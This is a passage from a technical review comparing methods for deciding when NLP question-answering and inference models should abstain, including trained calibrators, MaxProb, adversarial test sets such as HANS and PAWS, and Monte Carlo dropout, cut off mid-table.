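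| Without the passage length | 19.79 | 51.7% |
| Without any softmax probability | 26.41 | 24.6% |

Without the softmax probabilities, the calibrator does much worse than plain MaxProb, so it refines the softmax signal rather than replacing it. Removing only the highest probability makes almost no difference, presumably because the next four largely determine it, since the top one is usually large when they are small.

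Passage length matters most among the other inputs. Dropping it removes 1.32 of the 2.07 points that the calibrator gained over MaxProb. Kamath and colleagues offer two reasons. A longer passage has more candidate answers, which makes a mistake more likely in any domain. Passage length also differs greatly between datasets, so it is a clue to where a question came from.

A calculation from the accuracies in the study suggests that this hint is a large part of what the lengths contribute. A system that ranked every SQuAD question above every unfamiliar one, but ordered the questions within each group at random, would have an AUC of about 25.5 on these test sets. The calibrator with only the two lengths came close to that, at 26.41. This doesn't prove that the lengths act as a domain label, but it fits the earlier finding that a detector trained to recognize SQuAD questions, with the same seven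 inputs, scored 24.23.

The full calibrator therefore resembles Xia and Bouganis's combined image score, but its random forest learns the size of the penalty from labelled unfamiliar questions, some of which the model answers correctly.

The calibrator's dependence on passage length is also a weakness. Length helps when familiar and unfamiliar passages differ in length, so a developer who cut all passages to the same size could lose much of the benefit. Kamath and colleagues also tried question length and the number of words the question shares with the passage, but neither helped. They suspect that these features mean different things in different datasets. A long question in SQuAD offers more words to match against the passage, while a long question in HotpotQA may join two conditions, which a model trained on SQuAD handles badly. Replacing the random forest with logistic regression or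 a small neural network gave slightly worse results.

### How close the known domain has to be

The calibrator beat MaxProb in all 20 pairings, but the margins varied widely. The gains were largest when the known and unknown domains resembled each other. Labelled TriviaQA questions helped most with SearchQA, and vice versa, since both use web snippets as passages. NewsQA, the only other dataset not based on Wikipedia, helped with both. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, probably because none of them focuses on questions that combine several facts.

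The accuracy of the retrained question answering models shows the same pattern. Adding 2,000 SearchQA questions to the training data raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 48.4% to 56.6%, while adding the same number from any of the other three datasets raised it to at most 51.4%. On HotpotQA, adding questions from any of the other four datasets left accuracy between 42.9% and 44.4%, slightly below the 44.9% of the model trained on SQuAD alone. None of the four helped the answering model or the calibrator on HotpotQA.

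A developer would therefore want a known domain that resembles what users will ask, which weakens the claim that the test domain can remain unknown. The average of 18.47 is what a developer could expect from picking one of the four available datasets at random. A developer who can guess that users will paste in web text, and labels web text, should expect more.

### The share of familiar questions

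The advantage also depends on the composition of the test set. It nearly vanished when every test question was familiar, or every one unfamiliar.

In that experiment, Kamath and colleagues varied the share of SQuAD questions in the test set and always used the same share in the calibrator's training data. This favours the calibrator, because developers can seldom estimate accurately how many users will ask unfamiliar questions. A calibrator trained on an even mixture might do worse when nine in ten questions are familiar, but the experiment did not measure this.

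The null result on pure SQuAD also helps explain why the calibrator trained only on SQuAD did so well on the mixture. It can hardly have learned to rank SQuAD answers better, since that ranking had almost no room for improvement. What it learned about long passages and spread-out probabilities seems to have lowered its confidence on the other datasets, where both are more common. This explanation is an inference from the two results, and Kamath and colleagues did not test it directly.

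Training the question answering model on unanswerable questions did not help either. With SQuAD 2.0, which includes such questions, as training data, the calibrator's AUC was 18.38 instead of 18.47, and MaxProb's got slightly worse, rising to 20.81.

### When the developer has labels from the test domain

The ranking of the methods reverses if the developer can label questions from the domain users will ask about. Retraining the question answering model on such questions and thresholding MaxProb gave an average AUC of 16.35 (lower is better), while a calibrator trained on them gave 17.87.

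Retraining makes more of the answers right, while a calibrator can only decide which answers to show. Averaged over the five datasets, the SQuAD model answered 38.9% of the unfamiliar questions correctly. Adding 2,000 training questions from one of the other unfamiliar datasets raised this to about 41.4%, and adding 2,000 from the same dataset raised it to about 52.6%. On SearchQA, the hardest dataset for the SQuAD model, accuracy rose from 18.0% to 59.8%. Using labels from the right domain instead of another domain improved AUC by 3.3 points for the retrained model, but by only 0.6 points for the calibrator.

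So the calibrator makes sense when such labels are unavailable or the model can't be retrained. Many users can't retrain the model. A company that buys access through an interface, for example, may receive answers and probabilities but be unable to change the weights. It could still use the forest, which needs only the five highest probabilities and two lengths.

### Repeating the test with a stronger model

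Later work on large language models often replaces the random forest with a fine-tuned language model, as in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) and the learned selector of Terven and colleagues. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (Ye and Durrett, 2021) repeats the original design most closely. Ye and Durrett trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on SQuAD and gave a random forest the same seven inputs. They trained the forest on 1,000 SQuAD questions and 1,000 from the known domain, and again tested it on half SQuAD and half unknown-domain questions.

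They measure the area under a curve of average F1 against coverage, where a larger area is better. F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the accepted one. The table shows the two pairings of ordinary datasets.

| Known domain | Unknown domain | MaxProb | Seven inputs | 163 inputs with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 87.6 | 88.7 | 92.1 |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 88.7 | 91.4 | 92.3 |

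The seven-input calibrator also beat MaxProb by 0.6 to 1.4 points in the four pairings that involved an adversarial version of SQuAD. Kamath and colleagues' finding that a calibrator beats MaxProb therefore holds for a different model, though the gain again varies by pairing.

The calibrator in the last column also uses explanations of the model's behaviour. These come from LIME, which masks words of the question and passage at random and estimates each word's contribution to the answer from how the model's prediction changes. Ye and Durrett then add up the contributions by type of word. They found, for instance, that answers that depend on the proper nouns in the question are more reliable. Explanations raised the gain over MaxProb to 4.5 and 3.6 points, but each question took 2,048 runs of the model, compared with 30 for dropout.

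Ye and Durrett also tested on unfamiliar questions alone, after training the forest on 500 labelled questions from the test domain. The calibrator with seven inputs scored 76.6 on TriviaQA, against 76.7 for MaxProb, and 76.8 on HotpotQA, against 75.7. This agrees with the near-zero gain that Kamath and colleagues found when every test question was unfamiliar. With 100 labelled questions, the calibrator did worse than MaxProb on both datasets, scoring 74.8 on TriviaQA and 75.2 on HotpotQA, so a developer with very few labels is better off using MaxProb.

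Retraining on 500 questions from the test domain and using MaxProb again scored higher than the seven-input calibrator on both datasets, with 82.5 against 76.8 on HotpotQA and 77.6 against 76.6 on TriviaQA. The calibrator with explanations scored 78.7 on TriviaQA, slightly above retraining, but it did clearly worse on HotpotQA, where retraining had raised the share of exactly right answers from 50.7% to 54.3%.

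Retraining on the wrong domain can lower the score, a risk the calibrator avoids. A model retrained on HotpotQA and tested on TriviaQA scored 74.0 with MaxProb, below the original model's 76.7, whereas a seven-input calibrator trained on HotpotQA scored 77.0. In the opposite direction, retraining was slightly ahead, at 77.2 against 76.7.

### Richer inputs

A calibrator given only seven numbers has very little information about a question. In *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) added the question answering model's internal representation of the question and passage to the calibrator's inputs, averaged over the words to give 768 numbers. They trained calibrators on SQuAD plus one other dataset and tested them on the remaining four, so the test contained no SQuAD questions.

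With Natural Questions as the known domain, Zhang, Gong and Choi report an AUROC of 66.7 for their MaxProb baseline, 69.2 for a calibrator using the inputs of Kamath and colleagues, including dropout, and 72.1 for the best calibrator using the internal representation. With HotpotQA as the known domain, the figures were 56.5, 60.7 and 68.8. These gains over MaxProb are larger than the single-domain results above would suggest. One explanation is that the test set mixes four unfamiliar datasets, and the model is right far more often on some than on others. Another is that the baseline was weaker than usual, because Zhang, Gong and Choi describe its score as the sum of two logits, without the softmax that would make it a probability.

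They also trained a calibrator with no access to the question answering model's internals or probabilities. It received only the question and passage, as encoded by a general-purpose BERT, and learned from a few thousand examples labelled right or wrong. On the four unfamiliar datasets, it correctly predicted whether the answer was right 62.3% of the time, compared with 56.8% for MaxProb and 61.2% for the inputs of Kamath and colleagues. The calibrator without softmax probabilities in the ablation above failed badly, but its only inputs were two lengths. Much of the information in the internal representations concerns the domain. When they are plotted, a straight line nearly separates questions from SQuAD and HotpotQA, while right and wrong answers are much harder to tell apart.

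A system that searches for its own passages can also use its retrieval scores to estimate confidence. Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale*, studied systems with a retriever, which finds documents, and a reader, which extracts or writes the answer. The reader trains only on documents that contain the answer, so it is overconfident when the retriever returns irrelevant ones. For a system that writes its answers, rescaling the confidence of both parts together cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 55.1% to 3.75%, whereas rescaling the reader alone left it at 47.3%. Dhuliawala and colleagues report that joint rescaling also helps the system abstain on questions from outside its training distribution. Like passage length in the random forest, the retriever's score differs between questions to which the reader gives the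 same probability.

### Known out-of-domain data that did not help

Known out-of-domain data did not help in a later study of questions about images. Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, mixed ordinary questions from the VQA v2 dataset with questions from AdVQA, which people wrote to defeat models trained on VQA v2. Their selector was a small neural network that took the model's internal representations of the image, question and answer as input.

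The selector clearly beat MaxProb even when it was trained only on familiar questions. On a test set with 10% adversarial questions and OFA-Large, the strongest model, it answered 23.5% of the questions at a risk of 1%, while MaxProb answered 4.8%. Its AUC was 7.33, against 8.21 for MaxProb (lower is better). The selector also won when all the questions were familiar, with an AUC of 5.81 against 6.42. Kamath and colleagues had found almost no gain in that situation, which suggests that their result was due to the seven inputs their calibrator used and not to a limit of trained calibrators in general.

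Dancette and colleagues then added two known out-of-domain datasets to the selector's training data. OK-VQA has similar images but different questions, and VizWiz differs in both.

| Test mixture | Selector training data | AUC | Coverage at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% adversarial | familiar only | 9.34 | 19.0% |
| 10% adversarial | familiar and known out-of-domain | 9.36 | 18.5% |
| 50% adversarial | familiar only | 18.97 | 2.7% |
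| 50% adversarial | familiar and known out-of-domain | 19.08 | 2.6% |

They describe this as a decrease, contrary to the findings of Kamath and colleagues. The differences are tiny and come from single runs, so "no effect" is the safer reading. We would also expect no effect from the similarity results, because the adversarial questions use the same kind of images as the training set and differ only in being hard, and neither known dataset resembles them in that respect. The selector may also have had less to learn from extra domains, because the internal representations already contain much of the information that passage length gave the forest.

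Every calibrator needs labelled examples that the main model did not train on, since a model is right unusually often on its own training data. With CLIP-ViL, a model that fits its training data closely, a selector trained on the same data as the model answered 3.0% of the mixed questions at 1% risk, hardly better than MaxProb's 2.6%. Dancette and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the data into ten parts and training ten copies of the model, each without one part. They then trained the selector on each copy's answers to the part it had not seen. This raised coverage to 15.2% but required ten extra training runs.

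They also fixed the threshold in advance on familiar questions, as an operator would have to, whereas Kamath and colleagues found the best coverage afterwards. Their score gives up to one point for a right answer, subtracts 100 for a wrong one and counts an abstention as zero. A system that never answers scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. With 10% adversarial questions, OFA-Large scored 0.2 with MaxProb and 9.9 with the selector. With larger shares of adversarial questions, most systems scored below zero, so under this penalty they would have done better to answer nothing.

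## Does the advantage hold on other tasks and on adversarial tests?

A calibrator that does well on mixtures of reading questions may still fail on other language tasks or on examples designed to fool models. Varshney and colleagues tested both possibilities in 2022 with 17 datasets from three tasks. They concluded that no method they tried "consistently and considerably outperforms MaxProb". This seems to contradict Kamath and colleagues, but most of the conflict comes from differences in test design. The results in the 2022 study's tables are also somewhat more favorable to the calibrators than its written conclusions.

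### Three tasks, six models

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (the label "neutral"). The study used three datasets for this task: SNLI, whose premises are image captions; MNLI, which draws on several genres of writing; and DNLI, which consists of dialogue. Duplicate detection means deciding whether two texts mean the same thing. For this, the study used QQP, which contains pairs of questions from Quora, and MRPC, which contains pairs of sentences from the news. For question answering, it used SQuAD and the five unfamiliar datasets that Kamath and colleagues had used.

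Varshney and colleagues fine-tuned a separate BERT-base model on each of SNLI, MNLI, DNLI, QQP, MRPC and SQuAD. They tested each model on familiar data, the other ordinary datasets for its task, and adversarial test sets.

MaxProb had five rivals. Two of them were Monte Carlo dropout and label smoothing, which changes how the answering model learns and then uses that model's own MaxProb. The other three were calibrators:

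- **Forest classifier.** A random forest predicts whether the answer is right. For question answering it gets the seven inputs that Kamath and colleagues used. For the other tasks it gets the lengths of the two texts, the probability of each label and the predicted label.
- **Forest regressor.** This forest gets the same inputs but learns a graded target, $(1 + \text{MaxProb})/2$ for a right answer and $(1 - \text{MaxProb})/2$ for a wrong one. An answer with a MaxProb of 0.9 has a target of 0.95 if it is right and 0.05 if it is wrong.
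- **Transformer calibrator.** A second BERT-base model reads the input text itself and learns to predict whether the first model's answer is right. It does not see the softmax probabilities.

All three calibrators were trained only on held-out examples from the answering model's own training domain, without the known out-of-domain data that had added to the calibrator's gain in 2020.

### Ordinary test data

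On familiar data, the risk–coverage AUCs (in per cent, lower is better) were as follows.

| Training data | MaxProb | Label smoothing | Forest classifier | Forest regressor | Transformer calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.78 | 2.70 | 2.57 | 2.61 | 7.02 |
| MNLI | 5.47 | 5.18 | 5.16 | 5.28 | 13.51 |
| DNLI | 7.36 | 5.13 | 3.88 | 3.90 | 5.46 |
| QQP | 2.00 | 2.08 | 2.04 | 2.07 | 4.21 |
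| MRPC | 6.13 | 6.08 | 6.17 | 6.52 | 13.35 |
| SQuAD | 6.71 | not tested | 6.15 | 6.25 | 14.72 |

The two forests stay within about 0.6 points of MaxProb everywhere except on DNLI, where they nearly halve the AUC. Varshney and colleagues trace this gain to one input, the predicted label. The DNLI model was right 94% of the time when it predicted entailment, 91% when it predicted contradiction and only 76% when it predicted neutral. If an entailment answer and a neutral answer both have a MaxProb of 0.8, MaxProb ranks them equally, while the forest gives the entailment answer a higher score.

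The next table shows the averages over the unfamiliar datasets for each task.

| Training data | MaxProb | Label smoothing | Forest classifier | Forest regressor | Transformer calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 23.34 | 22.42 | 22.47 | 23.12 | 34.74 |
| MNLI | 16.48 | 16.94 | 14.16 | 14.84 | 26.12 |
| DNLI | 53.59 | 53.04 | 52.35 | 53.08 | 53.58 |
| QQP | 31.72 | 27.92 | 31.09 | 28.53 | 38.25 |
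| MRPC | 40.46 | 39.05 | 39.82 | 39.99 | 39.75 |
| SQuAD | 46.73 | not tested | 45.93 | 45.94 | 60.31 |

Both forests beat MaxProb in all six rows, by about 1.1 points on average, but most of their out-of-domain gains are too small to call considerable. According to the text, only dropout, with the model trained on QQP, notably improved out-of-domain results. The table doesn't quite support this, because in the same row label smoothing gained 3.8 points and the forest regressor 3.2.

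The forest classifier's best out-of-domain result came with the model trained on MNLI, where the AUC fell from 16.48 to 14.16. Varshney and colleagues do not explain this gain, but the predicted label probably helps here too. SNLI and DNLI use the same three labels as MNLI, so if the MNLI model is less reliable when it predicts neutral, that weakness could carry over. A calibrator can use what it learned from in-domain data wherever the model's mistakes follow the same pattern. A question answering model has no short list of labels, and the gain on that task was only 0.80 points.

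Unlike a calibrator, label smoothing produces a different model with different answers, so part of any gain or loss may come from a change in accuracy rather than in ranking. The tables also give no error bars, so differences of a few tenths are hard to interpret.

### Why the transformer calibrator fails

The calibrator with the most information about the text did worst. Its AUC on unfamiliar questions was 60.31, about what a random order would give, since a random order gives an AUC roughly equal to the model's error rate. The SQuAD model that Kamath and colleagues trained got 61.1% of the questions wrong, averaged over the same five datasets. The two studies trained separate models, so the comparison is only approximate.

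Varshney and colleagues suggest that correctness is hard to predict directly from text because the embeddings (the model's internal numerical representations) of inputs it answers correctly and incorrectly do not differ much. The embedding plots of Zhang, Gong and Choi are consistent with this, but their calibrator, which takes the text as input, still did better than MaxProb.

The training data may explain the difference. Zhang, Gong and Choi trained their calibrator on SQuAD and a second dataset on which the answering model was much less accurate. A calibrator can easily recognize the dataset from the text, and doing so is enough to perform fairly well on this mix. The transformer calibrator of 2022 was trained on a single domain, so it lacked this clue. It also had few errors to learn from, since the SNLI model got only about 9% of its familiar examples wrong. The weak MaxProb baseline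 of Zhang, Gong and Choi probably contributed too.

A calibrator that reads the text but not the probabilities also lacks the strongest signal available, as Kamath and colleagues found when they removed the softmax inputs from their forest. The poor result is therefore evidence against this design, but we can infer little from it about calibrators that combine text with softmax probabilities.

### What the adversarial sets do

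Adversarial test sets target shortcuts, which are superficial cues that usually lead to the right answer in the training data. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied three shortcuts in natural language inference and built HANS, a test set with many examples where these shortcuts give the wrong answer.

- **Lexical overlap.** The model assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made of the same words. "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not entail "The judge thanked the lawyer".
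- **Subsequence.** The model assumes that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its own words. "The teacher near the dancers slept" does not entail "The dancers slept".
- **Constituent.** The model assumes that a premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it. "If the guests left, the waiter rested" does not entail "The guests left".

McCoy and colleagues found that models trained on MNLI, BERT among them, did very poorly on HANS.

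*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) applies the same idea to duplicate detection. The dataset has 108,463 pairs of sentences that share most of their words, but only some of the pairs match in meaning. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" have identical words but different meanings. Zhang and colleagues made the pairs by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back, and then had people judge them. The best models trained on existing datasets got fewer than 40% of the pairs right. Adding PAWS examples to the training data raised this to 85%.

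The Stress Test for natural language inference has three parts. The competence part requires the model to understand antonyms and numbers. The distraction part adds irrelevant material, such as a clause that is always true. This material changes the word overlap or introduces a negation without affecting the correct label. The noise part adds spelling mistakes. Varshney and colleagues also used Breaking NLI, whose pairs require simple inferences about word meanings, and a diagnostic set that covers a range of linguistic phenomena.

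It is unclear which adversarial set the paper used for its question answering results. It lists SQuAD and five ordinary datasets for that task, and the datasets it names for the three tasks already add up to 17.

### The adversarial results

| Training data | MaxProb | Label smoothing | Forest classifier | Forest regressor | Transformer calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 32.40 | 31.70 | 33.00 | 33.95 | 40.68 |
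| MNLI | 28.39 | 28.55 | 29.57 | 29.67 | 35.79 |
| DNLI | 51.85 | 53.67 | 52.91 | 52.83 | 58.13 |
| QQP | 60.90 | 61.92 | 61.22 | 60.68 | 60.25 |
| MRPC | 63.88 | 64.99 | 64.99 | 65.13 | 64.22 |
| SQuAD | 33.69 | not tested | 33.27 | 33.18 | 47.87 |

The preprint reports that all the approaches fail even to match MaxProb on adversarial data. The introduction of the published version softens this to "most", but its results section still reports that all of them make selective prediction worse, and the conference poster reports a performance degradation without qualification. In the tables, however, other methods beat MaxProb in seven of the 35 comparisons on adversarial data, counting both dropout settings. Four of the seven are in question answering, where only the transformer calibrator does worse than MaxProb. The other three are label smoothing with SNLI, and the forest regressor and the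 transformer calibrator with QQP.

None of the calibrators' seven wins exceeds 0.7 points, which is too small a gain to justify preferring a calibrator. The calibrators are usually slightly worse. This pattern is most reliable in natural language inference, where the forest regressor lost 1.27 points on average and the forest classifier lost 0.95.

For the model trained on DNLI, the forest classifier's success on familiar data did not carry over to adversarial data. The classifier lowered the AUC (lower is better) by 3.48 points on familiar data and by 1.24 on unfamiliar data, but raised it by 1.06 on adversarial data.

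### An average risk above 60%

The two duplicate-detection models had AUCs above 60 on PAWS with every method, meaning that, averaged over all coverage levels, more than 60% of the answers they gave were wrong. Random guessing between the task's two possible answers would be wrong half the time at any coverage.

This is partly because the models are inaccurate and partly because their confidence has stopped being useful. An accurate ranking could still rescue a poor model. If a model gets a fraction $e$ of a large test set wrong and a perfect score puts every right answer first, the risk is zero up to a coverage of $1 - e$ and then rises to $e$. The area under this curve is

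$$\text{best possible AUC} = e + (1 - e)\ln(1 - e)$$

For a model that is wrong 60% of the time, a perfect ordering of its answers gives about 23% and a random ordering gives 60%. If the BERT models had error rates near those that Zhang, Baldridge and He reported, MaxProb ranked the PAWS answers about as well as a random ordering would have. Varshney and colleagues don't report accuracy on PAWS, so this is an estimate. A near-random MaxProb ranking would also explain why the transformer calibrator, which ignores the softmax and does badly nearly everywhere else, has the best score for the QQP model on PAWS.

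### Why familiar errors do not predict adversarial ones

A calibrator learns from the errors in its own training examples. In an ordinary dataset, pairs with high word overlap are usually duplicates, so a model that relies on overlap is usually right and confident on them, and the calibrator learns to treat the model's confident answers as reliable. On PAWS, such answers are often wrong, but the lengths and softmax probabilities are much the same. The calibrator's training examples did not include this failure, and none of its inputs would reveal it.

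Inputs that help on familiar data may even do harm here. A forest that has learned to trust entailment answers more than neutral ones will rank them higher on HANS, where a model that follows the shortcuts predicts entailment even when the premise does not entail the hypothesis. This is a plausible reason for the losses in the inference rows, though the study does not test it.

Tasks with two labels pose a further obstacle. Knowing that the model's answer is wrong means knowing the right answer, so a calibrator that reliably caught errors on PAWS would itself have solved PAWS. Ye and Durrett met the same problem when they moved a model trained on MNLI to QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The model got 50.5% of the pairs right, no better than guessing. A forest trained on 500 labelled QNLI pairs, with the class probabilities as inputs,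 was 56.7% accurate at predicting whether the model was right. Adding features that describe the words in each pair raised this to 74.0%, but the forest was in effect learning QNLI from the 500 labels. Ye and Durrett found no sign that such a calibrator carried over between QNLI and MRPC, the other task they tried.

### Misleading sentences in question answering

The standard adversarial test for reading questions adds a sentence to the end of a SQuAD passage. The sentence resembles the question but contains a false answer, and the true answer remains in the passage. The RoBERTa model that Ye and Durrett trained gave exactly the right answer to 85.5% of ordinary SQuAD questions and 62.1% of the altered ones.

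MaxProb helped very little on these questions. The model's average F1 was 68.0 on all of them and 72.4 on the quarter with the highest MaxProb. On TriviaQA, the same selection raised F1 from 62.1 to 82.1. The model evidently gives wrong answers with high confidence when a misleading sentence matches the question well, whereas its wrong answers to unfamiliar trivia questions more often have low confidence.

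A calibrator helped only if its training data included the attack. The table shows the area under the F1-coverage curve on the altered questions. Higher is better, and MaxProb scored 70.9.

| Calibrator training data | Seven inputs | Inputs with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 500 altered SQuAD questions | 76.8 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 70.5 | 69.3 |
| HotpotQA | 70.6 | 68.8 |

After training on 500 altered questions, the calibrator with explanations reached an F1 of 92.3 on the quarter of questions it was most confident about, close to the model's 92.2 on ordinary SQuAD. The same inputs did not help when the calibrator was trained on another ordinary dataset, so a lack of information about the question does not fully explain the failure to transfer.

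Zhang, Gong and Choi found much the same with a different set of calibrators. They trained them on 6,000 questions from six ordinary datasets and tested them on altered SQuAD questions. The AUROC was between 52.2 and 55.1, depending on the inputs, where 50 is random. Training on altered questions raised the best calibrator's AUROC to 65.2, but the calibrator with the inputs of Kamath and colleagues rose only from 52.2 to 53.7. Ye and Durrett obtained a larger gain, 5.9 points, with similar inputs. The two studies used different models and measures, and neither explains the discrepancy.

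A developer who has examples of the attack can do better by retraining the answering model. Ye and Durrett fine-tuned their model on the same 500 altered questions and raised its exact-match accuracy from 62.1% to 77.3%. The retrained model scored 92.7 with plain MaxProb on the measure in the table.

### A calibrator that takes difficulty into account

The same group also proposed a better calibrator in *Towards Improving Selective Prediction Ability of NLP Systems* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2020; revised in 2022 to include the baselines above). They changed the target that the forest learns, starting from the idea that a model learns easier examples early in training.

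To measure this, they tested the model on the held-out examples after each of its three passes through the training data and recorded the probability it gave to the correct label. The average of these probabilities is $s$, and the difficulty of the example is $1 - s$. The target for the calibrator then combines $s$ with MaxProb:

$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(s, \text{MaxProb}) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0.5 - \tfrac{1}{2}\min(s, \text{MaxProb}) & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

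Suppose the model's probability for the correct label is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 after the three passes. Then $s$ is 0.7 and the target is 0.95. The developer needs the difficulty only for training, so a new question requires no extra runs of the model. The forest also receives more inputs, including the similarity of the two sentences, the number of words they share, and whether they contain negations or numbers.

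Among wrong answers, the rule trains the forest to give more confidence to the worst mistakes. When the model is wrong with a MaxProb of 0.9 and a steady 0.1 for the correct label, the target is 0.45. When it is wrong with a MaxProb of 0.5 and a steady 0.4 for the correct label, the target is 0.30. Varshney and colleagues nevertheless report that this target worked better than one based on MaxProb or difficulty alone.

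They express their results as the share of the gap between MaxProb and the best possible AUC that each calibrator closes.

| Model and test data | MaxProb AUC | Forest classifier | Difficulty-based calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI model, SNLI | 2.78 | +8.97% | +15.81% |
| SNLI model, MNLI | 14.22 | +0.40% | +2.19% |
| SNLI model, Stress Test | 31.57 | +0.55% | +5.64% |
| MRPC model, MRPC | 6.13 | −0.82% | +6.19% |
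| MRPC model, QQP | 40.46 | +2.0% | +13.9% |

The 5.64% out-of-domain gain for natural language inference in the abstract is the gain on the Stress Test. The gain on MNLI is less than half as large. The Stress Test gain amounts to at most 1.8 points of AUC, and it comes from the competence (8.01%) and distraction (6.60%) parts, with almost no gain on noise (0.22%). The ordinary forest classifier did better on distraction, at 8.27%.

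The difficulty-based calibrator's 13.9% gain on QQP is less impressive than it looks, because MaxProb did slightly worse there than a random order would. The forest classifier closes 2.0% of the gap between MaxProb and the best possible AUC, which is 0.64 points in the out-of-domain table above, so the whole gap is about 32 points and the best possible AUC is about 8. By the formula for the best AUC, this implies that the model got about 38% of the QQP pairs wrong. A random order would then have an AUC of about 38, compared with 40.46 for MaxProb. The calibrator lowers the AUC to about 36, only a little better than random.

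These results still qualify the claim that calibrators always do worse on adversarial data. A calibrator trained only on familiar examples can gain a little on the Stress Test, which the 2022 study counts as adversarial and this paper calls out-of-domain. This paper did not test HANS or PAWS, where the shortcuts are more deliberately reversed.

### Reconciling the 2020 and 2022 findings

Kamath and colleagues (2020) and Varshney and colleagues (2022) disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. The 2020 test sets mixed familiar and unfamiliar questions, while each 2022 test set came from a single dataset, and the study averaged the results. The 2020 calibrator partly corrected overconfidence on unfamiliar questions, but that overconfidence does not lower scores in the 2022 design, because familiar and unfamiliar questions are never ranked against each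 other.

For the SQuAD model, Varshney and colleagues found a gain of 0.56 points on familiar questions and 0.80 on unfamiliar ones, which fits the near-zero gain that Kamath and colleagues found in 2020 on unmixed test sets. The 2022 calibrators' lack of known out-of-domain data can't be the main reason the studies' overall results differ, because the calibrator that Kamath and colleagues trained on SQuAD alone also beat MaxProb on the mixture.

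Ye and Durrett directly compared the two designs on adversarial questions. Their calibrator with explanations, trained on TriviaQA or HotpotQA, did worse than MaxProb when every test question was altered. When they added SQuAD questions to its training data and mixed ordinary SQuAD questions into the test, it scored 90.9 and 91.7, against 85.0 for MaxProb. This is likely because the calibrator had learned what good SQuAD answers look like and could rank them above the answers to altered questions.

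Varshney and colleagues did not test mixtures for natural language inference or duplicate detection, so their study does not show whether the mixed-domain advantage extends to those tasks. It does show that a calibrator trained on in-domain data works poorly when all the questions come from a new domain, and worse when they are designed to exploit the model's shortcuts.

### Perturbed questions and language models

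Newer tests use models that write their own answers, and the tests use different perturbations. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested 19 confidence scores with Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on trivia questions and school mathematics problems. Only two needed labelled training data. One, LARS, is a small transformer that reads the question, the answer and the probability of each word in the answer. The other, SAPLMA, is a probe on the model's internal activations. The score most similar to MaxProb was the average log-probability of the words in the answer.

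Changing one or two characters in a question, or placing three earlier questions and answers before it, did little harm to most confidence scores. Telling the model to be confident and avoid hesitation did much more damage, especially to scores based on word probabilities, and particularly with GPT-4o-mini. Scores that compare several sampled answers held up better. This instruction distorts the model's confidence without changing the question, whereas PAWS and HANS mislead the model about the answer.

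Bakman and colleagues also checked whether a threshold chosen on one dataset still worked on another. They set the threshold to catch a target share of the wrong answers, then measured the gap between that target and the share it actually caught, averaged over all targets. The table shows this gap in percentage points when the test questions came from TriviaQA.

| Score and model | Threshold set on TriviaQA | Set on Natural Questions | Set on mathematics |
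|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability, Llama-3-8B | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| LARS, Llama-3-8B | 3.5 | 11.7 | 13.0 |
| SAPLMA, Llama-3-8B | 4.6 | 2.9 | 14.2 |
| Average log-probability, GPT-4o-mini | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| LARS, GPT-4o-mini | 4.8 | 12.5 | 28.9 |

The learned scores drifted more than the simple score when the threshold came from mathematics problems, and by far the most with GPT-4o-mini. This tests the threshold, not the ranking, so LARS could still rank answers better than the average log-probability while missing its target. An operator who cannot label questions from the new domain would still have to accept the missed target.

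Few tests compare abstention rules directly on altered questions. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a test, using questions reworded without changing the right answer. At comparable coverage, it compares the paper's own abstention rule with a rule based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are.

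## Do dropout and ensembles give better confidence than one softmax pass?

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles run several versions of the model on each question and compute a confidence score from all the outputs. This takes more computation than using a trained calibrator, but it doesn't require labelled examples that the answering model has not trained on.

Four studies compared dropout with MaxProb on language tasks, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Kamath and colleagues and Gu and Hopkins found clear gains from dropout. Xin and colleagues found that dropout did worse almost everywhere, and Varshney and colleagues found that the result depended on the task. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the formula that turns the outputs into a score.

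### The algorithm and its two scores

Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step, the network sets a random share of its units to zero so that no unit can depend too heavily on any other. Developers normally switch dropout off after training. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on to approximate Bayesian inference, which averages over many networks that fit the data instead of relying on one.

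1. Run the network once with dropout off and keep its top answer, $\hat{y}$.
2. Run it $K$ more times on the same question with dropout on, switching off a new random set of units each time.
3. Record the probability $p_i(\hat{y})$ that each run gives to $\hat{y}$, even if that run would have preferred another answer.
4. Combine the $K$ probabilities into one confidence score.

Researchers use two formulas for the last step, the mean of the probabilities and their negative variance:

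$$c_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i(\hat{y}), \qquad c_{\text{var}} = -\text{Var}\left[p_1(\hat{y}), \dots, p_K(\hat{y})\right]$$

The mean is high when the runs give the answer a high probability, while the negative variance is high when the runs agree on a probability, even a low one. Neither score changes the answer, so any change in AUC comes from the ranking.

An invented example with four runs shows how far the two can diverge.

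| Answer | Probability in four runs | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
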